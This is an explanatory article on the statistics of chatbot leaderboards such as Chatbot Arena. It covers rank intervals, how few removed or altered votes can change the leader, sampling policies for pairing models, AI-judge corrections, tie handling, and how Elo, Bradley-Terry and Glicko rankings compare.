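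The same strictness can hide real differences. The intervals of the March preview and o3 overlap, but the two models' scores differ by 18.5 points, with a standard error of about 8.8 if their errors are independent. A direct comparison would therefore put the preview ahead at the usual 95% level.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* builds its rank intervals from such direct comparisons. The method calculates an interval for the gap between every pair of models and makes these intervals wide enough that they all hold simultaneously. It accounts for the correlation between gaps, since A's gap to B and A's gap to C both contain A's error. A model's best possible rank is set by how many models are certainly better, and its worst by how many are certainly worse. With ten models, a gap has to exceed roughly 3.2 standard errors to count as certain. The March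 preview's rank interval is then 1 to 8, a little narrower than with Bonferroni's correction. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similar test and calls the order of two models "statistically resolved" only if the simultaneous interval for their gap excludes zero.

Readers who care about only one model can use a procedure from the statisticians Gao, Shen and Zhang. As *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises it, they keep an ordinary interval for that model, widen the others slightly, and then find the rank by counting, as Arena does.

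The full correction matters for the many readers who choose a model because it came first, since the leader is more likely than other models to have been lucky with its votes. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns tests with right and wrong answers, explains that simultaneous rank intervals, unlike ordinary ones, keep their guarantee even if people pick the models after seeing the results.

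That paper also tests a rule that treats two models as equal if their accuracy differs by less than 2 percentage points. Under this rule, models that had looked clearly separate overlap. A comparable rule for Arena might treat two models as tied if the higher-rated one's expected win rate is below 52%, which corresponds to a lead of less than 14 points. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon would then share first place no matter how many votes the site collected.

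### How few votes can change the leader

An interval describes what might happen with a new set of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM instead asked how few of a site's existing votes someone would need to remove to change the leader. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Testing the removal of every possible group of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote influences the gap between two models. A vote has more influence if its result was unexpected. If a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, the result differs from the prediction by 0.9, compared with 0.1 if it wins. Removing the loss therefore changes the model's score about nine times as much as removing the win, and in the opposite direction.

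To test the top of a ranking, the method takes the two models closest in score, with one inside the top group and one outside. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between their scores, removes the most influential votes, and fits the scores again. If the two models stay in the same order, it moves on to the next pair. A search of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

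The researchers refitted the scores each time, so every change they report really occurs. But the search can miss smaller groups of votes that would produce the same change, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together. The numbers below are therefore upper limits on how many votes must be removed. The last column uses Arena's old interval-based ranks and counts any change in the group of models sharing first place.

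| Data | Total results | Removed to change the leader by score | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 |
| MT-Bench, language-model judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 |
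| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | – |

Removing the two Chatbot Arena votes reversed the order of two GPT-4 previews, from November 2023 and January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which led originally, but both removed votes were losses for the January version, so it must have been second and moved up. It had lost to Vicuna-13b on a question about packaging Python code, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7b on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Both opponents ranked far below it. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred the GPT-4 answer both times.

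A single vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten, by swapping Gemini Pro and Mixtral-8x7b in 10th and 11th place. Changing the top three took 29 votes.

MT-Bench was steadier, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also had only six models, but the size of the gap between the leading models probably matters more than these differences. When the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena battle involving the second-place model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Removing the models in second through fifth place raised that number to 63. The basketball results support this explanation, since games aren't decided by votes, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 could change the top team. Replacing human voters with a language model did not consistently make rankings steadier or more fragile.

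The percentages also make the results look more dramatic than they are because they are shares of all the votes on the site, although every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. In November 2026, for example, Carbon led Argon by seven points. If Carbon's opponents were evenly matched with it and all votes had equal weight, removing about 86 of its wins would erase that lead. Those votes are 2% of Carbon's 4,255 battles, but less than 0.001% of the votes in the text ranking.

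### Why the worst case is not a forecast

The researchers searched about 1.65 billion possible pairs among 57,477 votes for a pair whose removal would do the most damage to the ranking. An accidental loss would instead remove both votes that helped a model and votes that hurt it, and the effects would largely cancel out.

Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. On Chatbot Arena, where each trial removed about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77% of the trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97%. In the other datasets, the leader never changed.

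Removing a random 1% of votes typically moves the gap between two models by only a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that loses first place in 23% of such trials must have been ahead by less than that. With an entirely new set of votes, the two GPT-4 previews would have been almost equally likely to come first, so keeping first place in 77% of trials does not mean Chatbot Arena's leader was 77% certain. The ranking was sensitive both to removing a few votes and to ordinary chance because the two models were practically tied.

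A lead can also be statistically certain and still fragile. Suppose A beats B in 51% of their battles:

| Battles | A's lead in points | Wins to remove to reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 ± 7 | 201 (2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 7 ± 0.7 | 20,001 (2%) |

More votes narrow the interval, but they don't change the share of votes that must be removed to reverse the order, which depends on the size of the lead. With a million battles, chance no longer plausibly explains A's lead, but the lead could still vanish if a filter wrongly kept 2% of the votes and those votes all favoured A. Worst-case removal is therefore most useful when someone suspects that particular votes are bad because of carelessness, a faulty filter or manipulation. Among other remedies, the researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are and filtering out prompts that do not distinguish between models.

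### Adding, reversing and removing

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended this kind of search to other changes. They removed votes, reversed their results, added new votes, and deleted whole models. They used the same data as Huang and colleagues except for Search Arena and MT-Bench's language-model judge. The table gives the fewest changes they found that replaced the leader, up to a limit of 5% of the votes. In the last column, they could choose which model won each added battle.

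| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because one model loses a win and the other gains one. On Chatbot Arena, adding nine votes was enough to change the ranking, even when the higher-scored model won every added battle.

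This search missed some smaller groups of votes. It removed five votes on Chatbot Arena, where Huang and colleagues had needed to remove only two, and 179 on WebDev Arena, where they had needed only 18. A result may therefore look robust only because the search missed a smaller group.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a much stricter definition of a change in rank, which required the lower model's interval to end up entirely above its neighbour's. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, this took 19 removed votes instead of two, or 12 reversed votes instead of one. Across the datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes to the votes on average. Comparing intervals therefore offers considerable protection, though 19 votes out of 57,477 is still very few.

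The overall order was much more stable than the individual ranks. The researchers measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. After the 30 most damaging reversals on Chatbot Arena, τ was still about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had changed order. That is a small change for a deliberate worst case, although the researchers describe the ranking as fragile by this measure too. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. The tennis ranking was far less stable, with τ close to zero after 30 reversals, but those were 11% of all its matches.

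Deleting a whole model had a larger effect. For each dataset, the researchers chose the model whose removal they expected to disturb the order most. On Chatbot Arena, this deleted 6.2% of the votes and changed the relative order of 28 of the 63 remaining models, one of which moved ten positions. On MT-Bench, it deleted 30% of the votes, but the order stayed the same. Models that had been compared with many different opponents tended to have the most influence, because they link models that have rarely or never been compared directly. Even with no bad votes, a site can cause this kind of change by dropping a model and its past battles from the fit.

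The researchers combined their results into a single robustness score for each dataset, which is less informative than the separate figures. MT-Bench scored 0.662 and Chatbot Arena 0.656, although changing the leader took 92 removals on MT-Bench and only five on Chatbot Arena. The researchers suggest a more practical use for the searches. If they show that a handful of votes decides a model's place, a site could collect more votes on the models concerned or delay the update.

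## Which models are paired, and how often?

Pair sampling is the rule a site uses to choose the two models for each battle. With M models there are M(M − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each model can meet M − 1 others and M(M − 1) counts every pair twice. That makes 1,225 pairs for 50 models and 44,850 for 300. If the site wants more votes on two closely ranked models, it has to show them more often, which leaves fewer battles for other models.

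Votes are scarce relative to the number of possible pairs. After 100 votes, the win rate of an evenly matched pair still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Getting 100 votes for each of the 44,850 pairs among 300 models would take nearly 4.5 million votes. At Chatbot Arena's early-2024 rate of at most about 2,000 votes a day, that would have taken more than six years. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, gave the time needed to collect votes as one reason for not testing every model. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of ordinary chats into battles, which brings in more votes each day.

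The shortage is more severe in the category rankings. Sargent and colleagues noted that in October 2026 the leader of Arena's mathematics ranking could have held any rank from 1st to 29th, and that the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

When the site opened in 2023, LMSYS used its own benchmarks to predict how models would rank, then favoured the pairings it believed would be strong. It later switched to uniform sampling, giving every pair the same chance, to cover the whole list better. By early 2024 it was concentrating votes on models of similar strength, because it was less certain which of them was better.

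### The adaptive rule of 2024

LMSYS then proposed a formula that uses the votes collected so far to choose the next pair. It favours the pair whose confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote. Each pair gets this weight:

weight = √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair and v is the variance of a single result. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more vote. The site draws the next pair at random, with probability proportional to its weight, so even low-weight pairs come up occasionally.

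For a plain vote on an evenly matched pair, v is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table compares two such pairs, with standard errors in percentage points:

| Votes so far | Standard error now | After one more vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0000 | 4.9752 | 0.0248 |
| 400 | 2.5000 | 2.4969 | 0.0031 |

Quadrupling a pair's votes cuts its weight to roughly an eighth, so a pair with 100 votes gets about eight times the weight of a pair with 400.

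The formula also gives less weight to lopsided pairs. If one model wins 90% of the time, v is 0.09, and the pair gets 60% of the weight of an evenly matched pair with the same number of votes. As the lopsided pair falls behind in votes, its weight rises again, so in the long run it gets about 82% as many votes as the even pair. The rule therefore mostly evens out votes across pairs, and when Sargent and colleagues simulated it with the plain vote variance, it chose pairs almost uniformly.

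The plain variance is a simplification. The formula in LMSYS's paper uses the variance of the inverse-weighted results, which is larger for pairs that the site planned to show rarely. If the pair with 100 votes also had a quarter of the other pair's planned share of battles, its weight would be about 16 times the other pair's instead of eight times. The weight also depends on which model LMSYS happens to list second, because the formula counts only that model's wins. If one model wins 90% of a pair's battles, the pair gets about three times as much weight when that model is listed second as when it is listed first.

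### Why the scores barely benefit

To test the rule, LMSYS fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated new votes from them. It then counted how many votes each way of choosing pairs needed to reach a given precision.

| Quantity to estimate | Target precision | Votes with random pairs | Votes with the adaptive rule | Extra votes needed with random pairs |
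|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix | 0.2 (20 percentage points) | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Bradley-Terry scores | 0.3 (about 52 points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The adaptive rule's gain nearly disappears for the scores because each score depends on many pairs. If 50 equally good models have 100 votes on every pair, the battles between models A and B supply only 4% of the information about the gap between their scores in an unweighted fit. The rest comes from their battles against the other 48 models. Doubling the votes on A against B would cut the error in that pair's win rate by 29%, but the error in the score gap by only about 2%. The adaptive rule sends votes to thinly covered pairs, whose score gaps the Bradley-Terry fit can already estimate from other battles.

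Inverse weighting limits the benefit further. In an unweighted fit, enough battles between A and B would eventually settle which has the higher score. If all 1,225 pairs have equal weight, even unlimited battles between A and B would reduce the error in their score gap by only about 2%, because the noise from their other battles would remain. A site that weights pairs equally should therefore spread a model's extra battles over many opponents, even if the only goal is to find out whether that model is better than its closest rival.

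### Arena's policy in 2026

Arena's published policy doesn't mention the 2024 formula. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version dated 30 April, sets these rules:

- At least one model in every battle must be publicly available.
- At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models only.
- Each public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and user experience".

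The April version of the policy gave one example of such adjustments, "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". By October, Arena had removed the example and extended the policy to agent sessions. The policy still allows adjustments, so Arena may still be favouring those models.

Arena had already disclosed the practice in its *two year celebration* (2025), which explained that it showed the best and newest models more often because visitors had asked for them. Arena's *our response*, a reply to critics, added that the company favoured the best models regardless of who had made them. Some of those critics had expected a consistent sampling rate across models. In a passage that the blogger Willison quoted, they described a policy from December 2024 as a commitment to one.

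The policy omits most of what an outsider would need to reconstruct the sampling. It does not specify how large the adjustments are, what counts as a new or leading model, or how long a model keeps its advantage. It also gives no sampling rate for unreleased models, which could appear in up to 80% of battles under the 20% rule. Arena has published each company's share of battles, but those shares do not show how often any two models were paired.

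Anyone with all the votes could count the battles for each pair, which would answer part of this question. In its older policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from 1 July 2025, including the models' identities. In the 2026 versions, it promises to share only a fraction of the data.

### What each priority costs

Arena's reasons for uneven sampling are sensible, but they conflict, most clearly for new models. Suppose a site has 50 models and receives 1,500 votes a day, about the level of early 2024. Under uniform sampling, each model appears in 4% of battles and gets 60 votes a day, so a new model needs about 17 days to reach the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before listing it. If the site shows the new model in 20% of battles instead, it reaches 1,000 votes in just over three days.

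One such model reduces the votes each other model gets by only about 8%. Five at once would reduce the votes each of the other 45 gets by about 44%. This is a realistic concern, because Arena added 13 models to its text ranking in September 2026.

Ranking the top models precisely requires a different allocation. The extra votes have to go to the models with less certain scores, so showing all the leading models more often is not enough by itself. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points but had only about a seventh as many votes. If their errors were independent, the margin of error on that gap was about 11 points. Another 12,800 votes for Carbon would reduce it to about 7 points, while the same number for Argon would barely change it.

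Arena argues that people come to try the best and newest models, and a site that kept serving them FastChat-T5, a model from 2023, would probably lose many of them and their votes. But battles between strong models give little information about the lower half of the leaderboard.

Showing all models equally often would treat developers most evenly, but Arena has moved away from doing so. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the site, found that proprietary models appeared in battles more often than open ones.

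Sargent and colleagues simulated a policy that shows leading models more often. They gave each of the top 30% of models a factor of three, a value they chose themselves, and every other model a factor of one, then multiplied the two models' factors to get a pair's weight. With ten models, each of the top three would appear in about 35% of battles and each of the other seven in about 14%, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. Based on the number of votes alone, the leaders' intervals would be about a quarter narrower than under uniform sampling, and the others' about a fifth wider.

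Such a policy can also make a site's intervals unreliable if the site doesn't weight its votes. The researchers checked how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true gap between two models' scores for all 45 pairs among ten models, and reported the worst result. Each rule below also picked a completely random pair one time in ten.

| Sampling rule | Pairs shown more often | Plain fit | Inverse-weighted fit |
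|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS's 2024 rule | Pairs with few votes | 88% | 88% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 policy | Pairs with leading models | 72% | 88% |
| Close scores | Pairs with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Top five | Pairs among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% |

Weighting brought the intervals close to their target under every rule, though models that rarely appeared still had less certain scores.

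### Adding an AI judge to the votes

A site could avoid part of this trade-off if it had a source of information that was easier to collect than visitors' votes. PP-Rank, which Sargent and colleagues proposed in November 2026, uses a language-model judge's predictions for this purpose.

For example, suppose the judge compares two models' answers to 30,000 prompts without votes and predicts that people would prefer model A in 70% of cases. In 1,000 other battles where people did vote, the judge predicted 71% for A, but people chose A only 65% of the time. The judge's prediction was therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%.

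This helps if the judge is good at predicting individual votes, because the difference between a vote and its prediction then varies less than the vote itself. The site needs fewer votes to measure that difference precisely. PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equations for the Bradley-Terry scores, with inverse weights for the human votes. It also estimates from the data how much to rely on the judge, so if the predictions are useless, their influence shrinks towards zero and the result is close to a fit on human votes alone.

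To test it, the researchers used answers by ten models to about 64,000 prompts. Each trial had 10,000 battles and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge assessed. The first test was whether a site could certify which of the ten models was best, with the other nine ruled out:

- With uniform sampling and human votes only, it succeeded in 38% of trials.
- With targeted sampling and human votes only, it succeeded in 52%. Nine times out of ten, this rule chose a pair with at least one model that might or might not be the best.
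- With the same targeted sampling and PP-Rank, it succeeded in 74%.

LMSYS's adaptive rule had done little to improve the scores, but targeted sampling helped here because the site was trying to answer one specific question, which model was best. It collected fewer votes on models that were clearly not the best, since those votes would not have helped.

In another test, the site concentrated on battles among the five current leaders. PP-Rank reduced the average squared error of the scores by 36% compared with a weighted fit on votes alone, and made the intervals 19% narrower. With the judge's help and 10,000 battles, it recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for the votes-only fit.

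The "human" votes in these tests came from a reward model, an AI system trained to score answers by people's preferences. The judge combined the scores of ten other AI systems. Predicting an AI system's choices this way is probably easier than predicting the votes of Arena's visitors, so the gains on a real site could be smaller.

The researchers also simulated how much money a site could save, using four models with prices taken from Arena's site in September 2026, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. The simulated site showed the two cheapest models more often, but still showed every pair often enough to keep the scores precise. With a perfect judge, meaning one that gave the exact probability of each vote, as no real judge does, the cost fell by 53% at about the same precision. The saving was 14% with a judge halfway between perfect and uninformative, and practically nothing with an uninformative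 judge.

### Sampling for several goals at once

All these methods aim at a single ranking. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, October 2026) proposes a sampling method for people who want different things from a model, such as good code or good prose. It looks for all the models that someone might reasonably choose, and drops a model only if another is better on every goal.

Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles on code and 40% on writing, B wins 50% and 60%, and C wins 45% and 35%. C drops out because A is better on both. A and B stay, unranked, because each is better than the other on one. Economists call the remaining set a Pareto frontier.

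In each phase, the site runs battles for each goal between every model still under consideration and opponents drawn at random from the whole list. A model's score for a goal is its average win rate in these battles, so the site doesn't need a Bradley-Terry fit. At the end of the phase, the method accepts models that clearly belong to the frontier and rejects those that clearly don't. The site then collects more votes to test only the undecided models, though the others can still appear as opponents.

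Shan and colleagues tested this method on three sets of real Arena votes, comparing it with three others that kept sampling uniformly instead of dropping settled models. All four found the right frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset, but the number of votes they needed varied widely.

| Data | Models | Goals | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Search | 8 | 9 | 5 |
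| Vision | 12 | 8 | 3 |

On some datasets, the strongest competitor to the new adaptive sampling method was uniform sampling with a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each goal. It needed between 1.2 and 18 times as many votes as the adaptive method.

"Right" meant that a method found the same frontier as the complete set of logged votes. The researchers drew votes from these logs with replacement, so they could reuse votes and never ran out. They also left out ties and "both are bad" votes, and kept only models that had been compared with every other remaining model on every goal. That reduced the text data from 52 models to 35. A live site has many pairs with no votes, especially among new models.

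The method's default settings also require many votes. With 35 models and five goals, a model still under consideration in the fourth phase has had about 6,300 test battles on each goal. The method can then reject it only if a rival's average win rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher on every goal. Leading models are often closer than that, so separating them takes further phases, each with about four times as many votes as the last.

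On a live site, visitors decide what to ask. To use the method, Arena would therefore have to work out which goal a prompt belongs to before choosing the two models, whereas it can assign prompts to its present categories after the vote. It would also have to wait for enough visitors to ask about the rarer goals.

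## Would another ranking method give another order?

The same votes can produce a different order under a different formula. One choice is how to handle ties, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win for one model or the other. In the battles LMSYS published in 2024, visitors chose "tie" or "both are bad" about 36% of the time.

### Three ways to handle a tie

A site can count a tie as half a win for each model, drop it, or use a formula that gives ties a probability of their own. Two such formulas are about as old as the moon landing. In the Rao-Kupper formula (1967), a voter names a winner only if one answer seems better by more than a threshold, η. If x is A's lead over B in strength, then:

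P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − x))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + x))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's formula (1970) gives a tie its own weight, ν, so the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions e^(x/2) : ν : e^(−x/2). Both formulas become Bradley-Terry when η or ν is set so that ties have zero probability.

Suppose models A and B have each been compared with model C 100 times. A won 50, lost 20 and tied 30, while B won 65, lost 30 and tied 5. Each of the two tie formulas below uses the same value of its parameter, η or ν, for both pairs.

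| Treatment of ties | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 108 | 127 | B |
| Dropped | 159 | 134 | A |
| Rao-Kupper | 101 | 148 | B |
| Davidson | 133 | 157 | B |

A seldom loses to C but often ties with it, and dropping the ties hides this. Davidson's fit matches each model's wins plus half its ties. If every pair has the same number of battles, it therefore gives the same order as counting each tie as half a win, though the gaps between scores differ.

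When all models tie about equally often, dropping ties mostly changes the scale of the scores. If 36% of votes are ties, a 63-point lead with ties counted as half wins becomes a 100-point lead without them. The confidence intervals widen by nearly the same proportion, so a reader would be about as sure as before which model is better.

### How Arena counts ties now

LMArena describes Arena-Rank, the software behind its rankings, as a Bradley-Terry model with an extension for features such as style, and lists no separate formula for ties. The example on the LMArena package page fits the model to the column of winners without removing ties. Arena-Rank therefore most likely counts a tie as half a win for each language model, but LMArena doesn't explain in either place how the software turns "tie" and "both are bad" into numbers.

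The site's early Elo code counted a "tie" or "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. A user who quoted that code in the Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?* first thought these votes had no effect, then noticed that they pull the two models' ratings together. The user also suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* treats "tie" and "both are bad" as separate outcomes, so researchers who use Arena's data have to choose how to score them. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy scores a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. A Bradley-Terry fit on those scores would credit one of the two rejected models with a win. Chen and colleagues avoided this by giving each model half a win, and Shan and colleagues by leaving such votes out.

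The votes that Arena takes from ordinary chats are never ties. If ties count as half wins, the same two models will therefore look further apart in those chats than in regular battles.

### Equal models or an easy question

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are close in ability, but two very unequal models can tie because both correctly name the capital of France. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much ties indicate about the models, using about 160,000 Arena battles from three datasets covering text, search and vision. Between 30% and 40% of the results were ties.

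They replayed the battles in order and predicted each result from the scores at that moment. They predicted a tie when the two models' chances were close enough. They then repeated the test without changing any scores after a tie, although ties still counted in the predictions.

Ignoring ties improved accuracy by a relative 3.0% on average for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft built to match Xbox players. On the search data, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer votes.

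The gains are small, and the test used a version of Bradley-Terry that adjusts its scores after each battle, whereas Arena fits all votes together. Tang and colleagues measured prediction accuracy, which doesn't show whether any model would change rank.

In their second test, they looked at what makes a tie likely. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Most other scores made no clear difference, though the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Even among the 10% of battles with the widest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less common.

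That last result is weaker evidence against the usual reading of ties than it seems. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts only about 10% fewer ties between models 200 points apart. The Rao-Kupper formula predicts about 24% fewer, so the result is stronger evidence against that formula than against Davidson's.

Even if easy prompts cause most ties, dropping the ties isn't obviously right. Someone who mostly asks easy questions gains little from switching models, and counting ties as half wins reflects that. A ranking based only on decisive votes is more useful to someone who wants to know which model does better when the difference is noticeable.

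### Letting tie rates and correlations vary

Using a single threshold means assuming that all equally matched pairs tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues dropped this assumption in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). They had 1,374,996 battles among 129 models, and 20.4% of the battles were ties. A separate threshold for each of the 8,256 possible pairs would have been impractical, because many pairs had few votes.

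The researchers gave each model its own numbers, called factors, and built each pair's threshold from the factors of its two models. With one factor, a pair's threshold is the sum of two numbers, so a model that ties often raises the threshold in all its battles. More factors allow more complicated patterns. To test this, they fitted the scores to 90% of the battles and predicted the other 10%. Overfitting began with 20 factors, as the fit picked up quirks in the 90% that did not recur in the other 10%.

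The framework also allows for correlations between models. A model's performance in each battle can be thought of as its strength plus random variation. Two versions of the same model may do well and badly on the same prompts, so the difference between them varies less and the stronger one wins more often, even if its lead is small. If each model's variation follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a model with a lead of 0.5 wins about 64% of battles when the two vary independently and 69% when their correlation is 0.5.

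The votes don't reveal these correlations directly, because each battle includes only two models and the site doesn't record a separate score for each answer. The fit has to estimate them from win rates that a plain Bradley-Terry model predicts wrongly, and other departures from Bradley-Terry could produce the same win rates.

The extra detail changed the order very little. Across 30 fits, Ameli and colleagues found a Kendall's τ between 0.96 and 1. At 0.96, two rankings of 129 models disagree on about 165 of the 8,256 pairs. The top ranks were stable, and most changes were lower down.

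### Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and Markov chains

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared four ranking methods, including Elo and Bradley-Terry, which Arena has used, and Glicko. Glicko extends Elo by giving each model a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain its rating is. The deviation shrinks as the model plays more games, and a result has less effect when the opponent's rating is uncertain. NVIDIA's *Arena*, a tool for comparing items such as captions and generated videos, uses a later version, Glicko-2, and calculates its 95% intervals from the deviations.

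In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's battles at random and goes to the winner with a set probability, here 80%, or otherwise to the loser. If it is already on that model, it stays. The models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

The researchers wanted a method to have three properties:

- **Transitivity:** if most voters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the ranking should be A, B, C.
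- **Prediction accuracy:** scores fitted to 75% of the battles should predict the results of the other 25%.
- **Low sensitivity:** small changes in a method's settings should not greatly change its results.

One dataset came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 battles among 57 models. The battles were spread very unevenly, from 954 to 30,416 per model. The other dataset, SLAM, was a controlled comparison of 11 models with 2,858 battles, from 501 to 529 per model.

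| Method | Transitive orders kept, Arena | Transitive orders kept, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The prediction score compares predicted wins with actual wins for each pair. If a method predicts 60 wins for a model and the model gets 50, the score is about 0.91.

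Elo predicted the Arena results best, but the researchers advised against it. Its scores changed the most when they tried 100 different values of its setting K, and even averaging over more than 1,000 random orders of the battles did not give a stable ranking. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that even if models have fixed true strengths, Elo scores never settle on them, however many votes are added, while scores fitted to all the votes do. With K at 4 and evenly matched opponents, a model's rating keeps fluctuating by about 19 points around its true value.

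Daynauth and colleagues recommended Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for small or balanced ones. Michigan Engineering (2025), part of the researchers' own university, described Glicko as the most consistent method, especially when the numbers of comparisons were uneven. Glicko was nearly as accurate as Elo on the Arena data and much less sensitive to its settings.

The explanation for Bradley-Terry's lower accuracy is less convincing. The researchers argued that it overrates strong models because their losses are rare. Their example was GPT-4 Turbo, for which Bradley-Terry had a prediction score of 0.82 and the other methods 0.92 to 0.96. But that model had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so it lost almost a quarter of its decisive battles. A plain Bradley-Terry fit also reproduces each model's total wins, so it is unlikely to exaggerate a model's overall strength by much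 if the other votes are similar. The same pattern could arise if the fit ignored ties but the test counted them as battles.

Glicko's deviations don't fully explain its advantage either. After 954 even battles, a model's deviation is only about 11 points, too small to have much effect on its opponents' ratings. Yet on the Arena data, the rank correlation between Glicko and Bradley-Terry was only 0.81, meaning that models' positions typically differed by about ten places. On SLAM it was 0.99, equivalent to a single swap between neighbours. The two datasets differed in size and models as well as in balance, so the comparison can't show that imbalance alone caused the greater disagreement on Arena.

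### Why voters' tastes turn the fit into a Borda count

Bradley-Terry assumes one set of strengths for all voters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when voters' tastes differ in ways the model does not account for, the fit orders the options by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives three points to their favourite, two to the next and one to the last. Ranking by total points gives the same order as ranking by each candidate's average chance of beating the others.

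The theorem assumes unlimited votes and pairs chosen uniformly at random. When all pairs appear equally often, the fit orders models by total wins, because a stronger model has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent and each model's predicted total wins match its actual total. This holds even if individual voters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

In the earlier example of C doing unusually well against A, adding a third model reversed the order of the other two by a small margin. Differences in taste can make the effect much larger. Imagine 100 voters who rank three models like this:

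- 55 voters prefer A to B and B to C.
- 45 voters prefer B to C and C to A.

With only A and B on the site, A leads by 35 points. When C joins and every voter judges every pair, A still beats B by 55 votes to 45 and beats C by the same margin. But B beats C by 100 votes to none, so no voter ranks C first. B's average win rate is now 72.5%, against 55% for A, and adding C has reversed the order of A and B, with the Bradley-Terry fit putting B 92 points ahead.

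A beats every other model by a majority and still comes second. That isn't necessarily wrong, since 45 voters put A last and nobody ranks B below second. B is the better compromise, but A is the better choice for someone who wants the model that most voters prefer. Arena scores favour the compromise, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

Fleisig and colleagues looked for such effects in more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checked whether the remaining ones changed order. Including a family could move another model by one to four places. For instance, including the other Claude models raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two places.

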